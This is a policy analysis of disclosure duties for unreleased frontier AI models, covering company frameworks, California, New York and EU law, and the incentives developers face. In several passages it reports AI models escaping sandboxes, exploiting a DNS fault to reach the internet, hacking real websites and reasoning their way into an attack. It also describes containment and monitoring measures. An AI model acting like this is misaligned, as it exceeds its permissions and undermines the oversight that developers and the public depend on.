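Mills also reports a debate over whether the companies should stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use. Stix and colleagues predicted in 2025 that companies would do this, more for commercial reasons than for safety. If they do, a system card due at release will never be due for the models the companies themselves consider most dangerous. A company could keep announcing theorems proved by such a model, as both have done with unreleased models this year, without ever reaching the release at which it would customarily publish its safety tests.

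### Who should be told, and what

Neither METR nor Apollo Research asks for a full public system card on every unreleased model. Stix and colleagues want developers to prepare one before internal deployment and share it with the staff who will use the model and with selected government agencies. The public would get only an outline of how the company governs internal use, partly because details of its progress could push rivals to race. METR wants more openness, and thinks developers should publish how they decide to build more powerful models, how they will disclose dangerous capabilities and how they limit the risks of internal use. It also wants independent experts to examine these measures, but accepts that openness sometimes has to give way to security.

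The case for telling the public something about a model is stronger when its developer has advertised it. Rivals already know what the model has achieved, so the worry about racing is much weaker. The announcement has also given readers a one-sided picture, often suggesting that the same abilities will soon transform medicine or engineering. The developer could correct that picture with a short statement of who can use the model, what systems it can reach, which dangerous-capability tests the company has run and whether the model has exceeded its limits. None of this would reveal how to build or attack the model.

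The Erdős model also shows that the timing proposed by Stix and colleagues would not be enough. A card written before internal deployment would have reported the results of OpenAI's existing evaluations, which had missed the problem. OpenAI found it by letting a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring, which is a good argument for allowing such use. Anyone who read the card in April or May would have been wrongly reassured, unless OpenAI had added to it when the model first got out.

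## The case against requiring safety documents for unreleased models

The Erdős model showed that a safety document written early can mislead readers. Opponents of a disclosure duty can also make several other arguments, though few developers have made them publicly about unreleased models specifically. Some of these arguments come from critics of AI transparency laws in general, and many of the best statements of them come from researchers who favour disclosure and list its drawbacks to answer them.

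### Versions that no longer exist

A developer may have dozens of experimental versions, and the one that wins a contest in July may be discarded by September. A card for it would describe a model nobody uses and give readers little information about its replacement. Anthropic told Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", though it did not present this as an objection to disclosure (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

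A safety document can go out of date even when the model keeps its name. In an example from *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a company assesses an internal system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting new tools. By March it may be a substantially different system, although the company judged each change too small to report. Kwon and Casper discuss ongoing oversight as one possible remedy, without recommending it over others, but their example also supports the view that a one-off card is a waste of effort. Similarly, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and so did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

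Developers can avoid much of this problem by reporting on groups of models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report whenever a company's use of internal models changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Delaney and colleagues would generally let such a report focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model. An exploratory model can also be important. Anthropic counted its Model 2 among the exploratory versions, yet staff used it "heavily" for coding and generating data.

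The objection is weaker still for a model the developer has advertised, because the developer has already singled it out from dozens of unreleased models. A dated account of that version remains accurate after the company moves on to other models. Periodic reports could still miss a model that won a contest and was dropped between reports.

### The cost of testing

Google's biological tests of Deep Think required fifteen experts. Testing a contest model as thoroughly would occupy the same kind of experts, and the same few outside evaluators, who test products with millions of users. If only a handful of mathematicians use the contest model, that time could be better spent on the products. No prominent critic makes this argument about evaluators, but some make the general complaint about cost.

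In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault argues that disclosure laws are expensive to obey because they punish inaccurate or incomplete statements. Large companies have lawyers and policy teams to check every line, while a startup has to take people off its product. Perault is writing about released models, but a duty that covered unreleased ones would impose the same expense earlier. He works for a16z, a venture capital firm that has an interest in the matter because it invests in AI startups.

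Safety documents can be long and take months to prepare. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages (rud.is, 2026). For its pilot report the year before, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk as of early summer, finished the main draft on 20 August and then revised it in response to reviews. A company that wants to publicise a medal within hours of the closing ceremony would have no time for this. If it had to publish a safety document first, staff would be under pressure to write one quickly, and the result would probably be poor.

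Perault's concern for startups hardly applies to OpenAI and Google, and a law can exempt small firms. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to fall in the first round, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. They concede that they did not analyse the staff and time involved, so this is a guess, though a plausible one for companies that already write system cards. They also concede that complex agent tests are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computation. Cost is therefore a strong objection to requiring a full set of new tests for every advertised model, but a weak objection to requiring a statement of which tests the company has already run.

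Perault would require a short fact sheet at each release, listing details such as the release date, supported languages and benchmark scores. It would include nothing about safety, partly because he thinks the US Constitution limits what a law can demand. Courts allow governments to compel commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. Perault argues that making a company speculate about future risks forces it to express an opinion. If he is right, a requirement that a card give an overall judgment of risk is legally vulnerable, but a list of completed tests is much closer to plain fact.

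### Competitors and attackers

Charnock and colleagues list sensitive information that disclosure could reveal. Naming the family a model belongs to might alert rivals to a new training run long before release. Figures showing that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal models might push others to speed up their own automated research. Details of monitoring, or of weaknesses that testers had found, might help an attacker or a misaligned model evade safeguards. Kwon and Casper add that secrets a company shares only with a government can still be exposed through public-records laws or a security breach.

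The AI company xAI has made a version of this objection in court. Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* reports that xAI sued on 29 December 2025 over a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law forces the company to disclose proprietary datasets. A safety document need not describe training data in such detail, so the comparison is only partial.

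Most replies distinguish between what the public needs to know and what experts do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that transparency can expose vulnerabilities and trade secrets, but argues that general details of a model's risks can be public without undermining security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries, delaying the release of information about model families, and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They consider it fairly safe to describe methods for shaping a model's behaviour, but less safe to describe the specific safeguards that catch violations.

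These arrangements depend on who decides what to withhold. Anthropic redacted parts of its 2025 pilot report because they could aid misuse or were commercially sensitive. It showed METR the full text and asked METR to comment on the redactions, which is a real check. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's 2026 policy guarantees outside review on these grounds only when a model is "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic itself considers the report "significantly redacted". Otherwise, readers may have to trust the company's choice of what to leave out.

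### Documents that reassure too soon

An early safety document can do harm if it makes people less cautious. In August 2026 Anthropic downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for the contractor chats for eleven months. The company had not yet noticed this gap in February, so readers of its report that month could not have known about it.

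Anthropic's hacking incidents went unnoticed for about three months. The earliest was in April 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, and Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. An honest safety document written in May would have reported no breaches, because the company had not yet found them.

Cards for released models have the same weakness, and few people would abolish them for it. Publication also helps outsiders find mistakes. METR could dispute Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research because the company had published its reasoning. METR found, among other problems, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with overly coarse questions and too few respondents.

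The danger is greatest when a document gives a verdict such as "low risk" and least when it lists what the company tested, on which version and on what date. Requiring the company to correct the document would reduce the danger further. Outsiders still could not verify the contents, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge is a main limitation of their proposal.

### Models with no users and no tools

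A developer could reasonably question whether a safety document is useful for a sealed-off model that only writes proofs for a few researchers. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines a legal form of this objection, based on the Act's exception for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read the exception as covering only systems that a developer builds and uses solely for research.

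A developer that says its model has no access to the outside world is describing what it intended, and developers have been wrong about this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. Three of these cases led to the hacking of real websites. Casar's letter quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

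Those models had tools because Anthropic was testing their hacking skills. The incidents are weaker evidence about a model that can only produce text. The objection is sound for such a model, but it only justifies making the document very short. The developer could state that the model cannot run code or reach a network, who may use it, and how the company protects the weights. Outsiders have no other way to learn that the model is one of the harmless ones.

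### The incentive to stay silent

If publicity triggers the duty to publish safety documents, a developer can easily avoid it by not publicizing the model. If OpenAI had kept its olympiad result to itself in July 2025, the public would have lost the early news without gaining any safety information. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* reports that no broad US law requires developers to reveal alarming new capabilities, so keeping quiet about them is generally lawful.

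No developer or official seems to have made this objection about contest results. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, since they might have to report what they find. A rule that required companies to publish test results but not to run tests could discourage testing in the same way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an announcement is worth 10 units to a developer in customers, recruits and prestige. The burden of producing a full system card is 15 units, and that of a short notice is 2. Staying silent brings the developer no benefit, and no burden unless it has to produce a document anyway.

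| Rule | Announce and comply | Stay silent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 10 | 0 | Announce |
| Full card due on publicity | 10 − 15 = −5 | 0 | Stay silent |
| Short notice due on publicity | 10 − 2 = 8 | 0 | Announce |
| Full card due on internal deployment | 10 − 15 = −5 | −15 | Announce |

Under the last rule, the developer is worse off than it would be with no duty, but it pays for the card whether or not it announces. Staying silent therefore would not save it that cost, and announcing still adds 10.

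These results depend on the numbers. If the announcement is worth 20, perhaps because the model has settled a famous conjecture, the developer gains 5 even after paying for a full card. The publicity rule would then suppress minor results but not major ones. But the cost may also rise for more capable models. CDT (2025), a civil-liberties group, points out that these models may earn more, which makes any delay caused by a transparency requirement more expensive. If the announcement's value and the card's cost both double, to 20 and 30, the developer stays silent again.

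A short notice can also hurt a developer if it contains bad news. Suppose the model has escaped from its sandbox, and admitting this reduces the value of announcing by 12 in all. Announcing is now worth −2 to the developer, while a rival with a clean record still gains 8. The rule would then give the developer whose model most needs a warning a reason not to announce it. Admitting problems does bring bad publicity. The Next Web put Anthropic's missing filters in its headline, and Casar's office called the company's answers "troubling on its own terms". Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that companies risk lawsuits because any document the new laws require may be compared with what they tell investors and customers. Still, Anthropic published much of its bad news voluntarily, as thezvi notes with approval, so a company may value a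 reputation for candour enough to accept the harm.

If enforcement is weak, the developer can also announce and ignore the rule. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the chance of receiving it is one in four, so the expected penalty is 5. Announcing without the full card is then worth 5, which is more than either silence or compliance. The developer would still comply with a rule that required only the short notice, because complying is worth 8. If the chance of a penalty falls to one in twenty, ignoring the rule is worth 9 and the developer skips the notice too. If it rises to three in four, ignoring the full-card rule is worth −5 and the developer stays silent. At these values, no penalty, however large or certain, would lead the developer to publish a full card. CNA reports that California's new AI law applies fines of up to $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, to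 companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Developers could also evade a rule triggered by publicity by letting someone else make the announcement. A mathematician with early access might post the result, or an employee might do so from a personal account. If the rule didn't cover such posts, a developer would use them to avoid a full safety document even if they were somewhat less valuable than an official announcement, and to avoid even a short notice if they were nearly as valuable. A workable rule would have to count announcements by employees, since OpenAI announced its olympiad medal in a researcher's posts on X.

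The internal-deployment rule is the most vulnerable to weak enforcement, because it works only if the developer owes the card whether or not it announces its results. Kwon and Casper stress that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist. Suppose a silent developer hides its model and writes the card only if a regulator discovers it. If the chance of discovery is d, the developer's expected payoff from silence is −15d, while announcing reveals the model and leaves the developer at −5. Announcing is better only if d is more than one in three. Below that, the developer hides the model and keeps quiet about its results, just as it would under the publicity rule. The rule also does not cover a model that never enters internal deployment, so its developer could advertise it without any safety document.

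### Early disclosure in drug trials

Drug regulation reduces the incentive to stay silent by requiring information before anyone knows the result. Kwon and Casper note that pharmaceutical companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. Similarly, researchers record a trial's plan in a public registry before they recruit patients, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result.

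An AI developer could likewise publish a short notice when it enters a contest. In the illustration, it would give up 2 units in advance for a chance to gain 10, so entering would be worthwhile if it thought its chance of success was above 20%. The notice would also answer part of Tao's objection that a team can withdraw quietly after doing badly.

The comparison with drug trials fails because a drug company depends on outsiders. It needs patients and hospitals for its trials, and a regulator's approval to sell the drug. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers and profit from using it internally without anyone's permission. A trial also studies a defined treatment over a set period, while a model may change every week. Some of the most newsworthy AI results have no starting date at which a developer could register them. OpenAI did not have to enter a competition to try its model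 on Erdős's problem, and outsiders heard of the attempt only because it succeeded.

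## What company policies and laws require for unreleased models

Most of the main commitments, company policies and laws on advanced AI require a public safety document only when a model is released. None requires a safety document because a developer has announced a result. Several impose earlier duties, while the developer is training the model or using it internally, but these are mostly duties to run tests or report confidentially to a government.

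A developer with a duty to test must find out what its model can do but may keep the results private. A duty to publish requires the developer to tell the public only what it already knows, which may be little if it has run few tests. In July 2025, some duties to test may have applied to OpenAI's olympiad model, but no duty to publish a safety document about it seems to have applied.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

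In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, and to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", as quoted by Transformer. The reports were to cover safety evaluations and important limits on the model's performance. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, so they still applied in July 2025.

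OpenAI did not publicly release its olympiad model, so no report was due. It is less clear whether one was due from Google, which gave its gold-medal model to a few mathematicians, because the companies did not say whether giving invited testers access counts as a "public" release. They also set no deadline for the report. Even without a release, the companies promised to protect model weights and to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another. But they did not say what event would require them to share this information.

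At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, again including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories agree to assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agree to publish a safety framework and be open about how they follow it. They may withhold sensitive details, but should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

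The Seoul text therefore gave OpenAI a reason to test the olympiad model early, but let the company judge when that was appropriate. It did not call for a public report on any particular model. Neither pledge is legally binding.

### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI was working under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers any agentic system (one that carries out tasks over many steps) that OpenAI uses only internally, if it substantially advances the frontier of capability.

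It is unclear whether these rules required OpenAI to test the olympiad model. The company did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months, and the model wrote its proofs without tools, so on a narrow reading it fell into neither group. On a broader reading, the rules covered it as an agentic system that represented a substantial advance, because it worked for hours, included what Noam Brown called a "multi-agent component", and earned a gold medal. OpenAI does not seem to have explained which reading it used.

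OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments, but the olympiad model had no such deployment, so the promise did not cover it. Under the company's framework, a model at the High threshold generally needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a model at the higher Critical threshold also needs them during development. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was looking to revise the framework.

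Google DeepMind was using version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, under which it aimed to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. Once a model had reached a critical capability level, the company aimed to review a written safety argument before general release, and to inform the appropriate government authorities if the model posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. The aim of informing authorities could apply to the gold-medal model before release, but only if that model had reached a critical level, and the public would not necessarily hear of it.

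Google DeepMind published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025, five days after the programming contest announcement. This version extended safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach a critical level in machine-learning research, since those models are the most likely to speed up the company's own AI development. A model that a small team used for mathematics would still probably not require this review, because neither its purpose nor its scale of use would meet the conditions.

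Anthropic, which announced no gold medal that summer, set a different trigger for testing in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, required a new round of full tests when a model had become notably more capable than the last one the company had tested. A model met this threshold if it had a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts improvements in method as well as computation, or six months' worth of further training and other improvements. The tests were required whether or not the model was released, but Anthropic promised to publish summaries only when it deployed a model. It also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more protection than the company's standard level.

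Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, commits the company to publishing risk reports every three to six months. These reports can cover models that only its staff use. It is the only one of the three companies' policies that requires regular public reporting regardless of whether a model is released. If Anthropic had a model like the olympiad one, it could appear in a report if it added enough to the company's overall risk, but perhaps months after the medal.

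### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI has since described its controls before release in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November. The document divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, OpenAI's term for release. In the research stage, the company trains, tests and uses a model in sandboxes. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and a model needs a safety review to advance to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so it is unclear whether every model gets this further scrutiny.

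During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment because it cannot yet count on the model to behave well. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Virtual machines separate each model from the computer it runs on, and network barriers separate the whole cluster from the internet. To find weaknesses, OpenAI repeatedly has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

A model in internal deployment can reach far more, including the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's alignment at this stage, and it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It has also built a system that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

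These controls followed failures, including one on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a fault in the settings of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

The public would learn little about a contest model from the stages. OpenAI's research stage covers both training a model and using it within a sandbox. A model could work on olympiad problems there for nine hours without undergoing the review that precedes internal deployment. OpenAI could then announce the medal, since an announcement is not one of its stages. The company would have evaluated the model's alignment by then, but it does not appear to promise a public report on those evaluations before release.

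OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning produced the olympiad model, so such documentation might have existed before the medal if the team's work counted as a frontier run. However, OpenAI was still writing the detailed rules and described full safety cases as an aspiration.

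The other policy concerns incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing rogue behaviour, under which it would lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". The framework could cover an event like the Erdős model's escape to GitHub. It would not require OpenAI to publish anything about an unreleased model that behaved well or whose misbehaviour nobody noticed.

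### California's definition of "deploy"

California's SB 53 was the first US state law on the safety of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a note by the law firm Goodwin, gives its starting date as 1 January 2026, so it applied to none of the four contest announcements, but it would apply to a similar one now.

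California's *SB 53* (2025) covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model, even though neither step alone passes the threshold. OpenAI has not published the figure for its olympiad model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model would qualify.

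California requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. If a developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information is enough. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

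OpenAI ran its olympiad model itself, and the former medallists who marked the proofs received only the proofs. The company had therefore not deployed the model in this sense and would not have been required to publish a report.

Google's case is harder because the mathematicians who received its gold-medal model were third parties, but California's SB 53 does not count access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" as deployment. Google wanted the mathematicians' feedback to improve its product, which favours the exclusion. The mathematicians were also exploring what the model could do for their own research, which is ordinary use. SB 53 has no test for deciding which purpose is primary.

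### Internal use under SB 53

California also regulates models that are never released. A developer with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

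Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York both use the word "extensively" without defining it. It could refer to how many staff use a model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on its output. Daily use by hundreds of engineers would presumably count, but use by only the three-person team that prepared OpenAI's olympiad entry probably would not.

The same developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their own frontier models. This duty applies even if that use is not extensive, and it is the part of SB 53 most likely to cover a model like the olympiad one. Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly, but a developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

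The word "any" is also ambiguous. The legislature may have meant that developers must assess internal use and summarise all the results, or only that they must summarise whatever assessments they have made. On the second reading, a developer that had not assessed its contest model would have nothing to send, unless its own framework required an assessment.

In either case the summary is confidential. California exempts it from public-records requests, and the office must restrict access to staff who need to know. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly anonymised report on serious incidents, but it does not have to publish one on the summaries of internal use. Even full compliance would have left the public without safety information about the olympiad model.

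SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them reasonably and in good faith. OpenAI's medal posts did not discuss catastrophic risk, so they would probably have been lawful. A developer could face more legal risk for vaguely claiming that a model was safe than for not mentioning safety.

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives some formerly voluntary promises legal force. The promises covered depend on which document counts as the framework. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, for SB 53 and the European rules. It says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. If only the governance document counts under SB 53, California might be unable to fine OpenAI for neglecting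 those additional practices. The governance document's statement that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including development, would also be hard to breach because of the word "may".

### Incident reports and the case against OpenAI

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, even if the model is unreleased. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of the weights or loss of control of the model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts.

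The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. The Erdős model harmed nobody when it escaped its sandbox and posted a training result on GitHub, and the escape would probably fall outside this category because OpenAI has not described it as deceptive. The Hugging Face breach is a closer case. It happened during a test of hacking skills, but the test was not designed to make agents deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. Someone would still have to show that the agents deceived the company.

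California eventually sued over the breach. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, dated 16 November 2026, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 may still have applied, because the unfair competition law allows the state to sue over breaches of other statutes.

The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports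 OpenAI's reply that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

If the figure is right, SB 53 probably did not require developers to report most of those incidents, since few of them can have involved injury or a catastrophic risk. A state that wanted to know how often unreleased models exceed their limits would have to define "incident" much more broadly.

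### New York's RAISE Act

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article, so descriptions of the first version may be out of date. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

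Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. As in California, "deploy" means giving a third party access, so the olympiad model would not need a public report under either law. Large developers must also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

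New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew the statement every two years. Kwon and Casper note that the state learns from these filings which companies to watch, but not which internal models they have. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It could therefore exclude a contest model that OpenAI trained and ran entirely in California, but might cover the model if staff in a New York office used it.

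### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI's olympiad announcement and six weeks before the programming contest results. The European Commission could not fine companies under these rules for another year.

The main trigger for the act's duties is "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. The act defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. OpenAI did not supply its olympiad model to anyone in July 2025, so on the ordinary meaning of these words the duties would not have applied.

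A model used only inside the company that built it may still count as placed on the market. The act has a second concept, "putting into service", which applies to complete AI systems and includes supply "for own use". According to Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that most internal deployment meets this condition, because a company has to connect a model to tools and infrastructure before staff can use it for work.

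But the same recital also contains an exception for a company's own model in purely internal processes, if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It then adds that general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. There are two ways to read these sentences together:

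- The statement about systemic risk overrides the exception, so a company must meet the obligations for its most powerful models even when it uses them only internally.
- The statement covers only models that are already on the market for some other reason, so a wholly internal model stays outside.

The first reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the danger from a very powerful model does not depend on whether customers can buy it. The second fits the articles better, because they attach the duties to placing a model on the market. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries as untested.

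Even on the first reading, the olympiad model might not be covered, because the recital excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. An experimental model used only to attempt an exam fits that description. But if OpenAI's European staff had also used it to write code for ChatGPT, the company could hardly call its use pure research, and the work might well be essential to a product.

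The act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the computation threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. That can happen during training, long before release. However, the act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it and places it on the market. A company that never intended to sell a model could argue that it was not yet a provider and did not have to notify the Commission. Even if it did, the notice would not be a public safety report.

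The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, explains how companies can meet the act's duties. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a signatory assesses systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development. Kwon and Casper stress that this duty to test applies only to models within the scope of the act. The signatory sends a detailed Model Report to the EU's AI Office when it places the model on the market, but publishes a summary only if one is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

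Under the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model gets new tools or more test-time compute. A contest model can differ from a product in this way. If Google had placed a version of Deep Think on the market and then run it for hours on harder problems, this rule might have required a new assessment, but Google would have decided whether the change was material. Kwon and Casper find that if a model stays wholly internal, European regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents.

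### What regulators can find out

Kwon and Casper see a circular problem behind these gaps. A regulator must know about a model to establish that the law covers it, but often cannot demand that information until it has established coverage. Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025. The government could request code, training data and weights from developers, but would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill also bans non-compliant deployment, but defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban could not be enforced against a model that stayed in the developer's custody. Developers do not seem to have published a reply to the paper.

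A contest announcement partly removes the problem of regulators not knowing that a model exists. Kwon and Casper's argument is strongest for models that outsiders have no sign of, but OpenAI publicly disclosed its olympiad model and what it could do in July 2025. A regulator with the power to request documents could have written to the company within days. It would still have had to show that its law covered the model, and the definitions of deployment and placing on the market would have made that difficult.

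No federal statute had filled this gap by late 2026. Reuters reported in November that US legislators were still debating a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The main federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links its new outside assessments to the accord and says they support its promise to allow independent assessments of its safety controls.

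OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo will have access to selected unreleased models and will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. thezvi gives further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not to leave out a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

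thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. For a contest model, the larger difficulty is that OpenAI and the assessors choose what to examine. An unreleased model that wins a medal could be among the selected models, but winning the medal would not put it there.

### How the rules compare

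The last two columns of the table apply each rule to a model that, like OpenAI's olympiad model, is unreleased, advertised and perhaps in limited use by staff. If a rule did not exist in July 2025, the answers assume it did. They also assume that the model exceeds the computation thresholds, though outsiders cannot verify this.

| Rule | In force in July 2025? | Disclosure trigger | What is due, and who receives it | Testing required? | Public safety document required? |
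|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Yes, voluntary | Public release | Report to the public | Not until release | No |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Yes, voluntary | None for a specific model | General account to the public; more detail to trusted bodies | Yes, "as appropriate" during training | No |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Yes | Major deployment | Test results to the public | Unclear; depends on whether it is an agentic system | No |
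| Google DeepMind framework, version 2 | Yes | Critical level with serious unmitigated risk | Information to governments | Probably, if its capability jumped | No |
| Google DeepMind framework, version 3 | No; September 2025 | As version 2; internal reviews also cover some large internal deployments | Information to governments | Probably, but an internal-deployment review is unlikely | No |
| Anthropic policy, version 2.2 | Yes | Deployment; need for stronger protection | Summaries to the public; notice to the US government | Yes, if notably more capable | No |
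| Anthropic policy, version 3 | No; February 2026 | Every three to six months | Risk report to the public | Yes, if it may add significant risk | Possibly, in a later risk report |
| OpenAI stage reviews | No; described November 2026 | None before release; a move between stages triggers review | Safety review inside OpenAI | Yes | No |
| California SB 53, transparency report | No; January 2026 | Third-party access | Report to the public | Through the developer's framework | No |
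| California SB 53, internal use | No; January 2026 | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Confidential summary to the state | Unclear; depends on "any assessment" and the framework | No |
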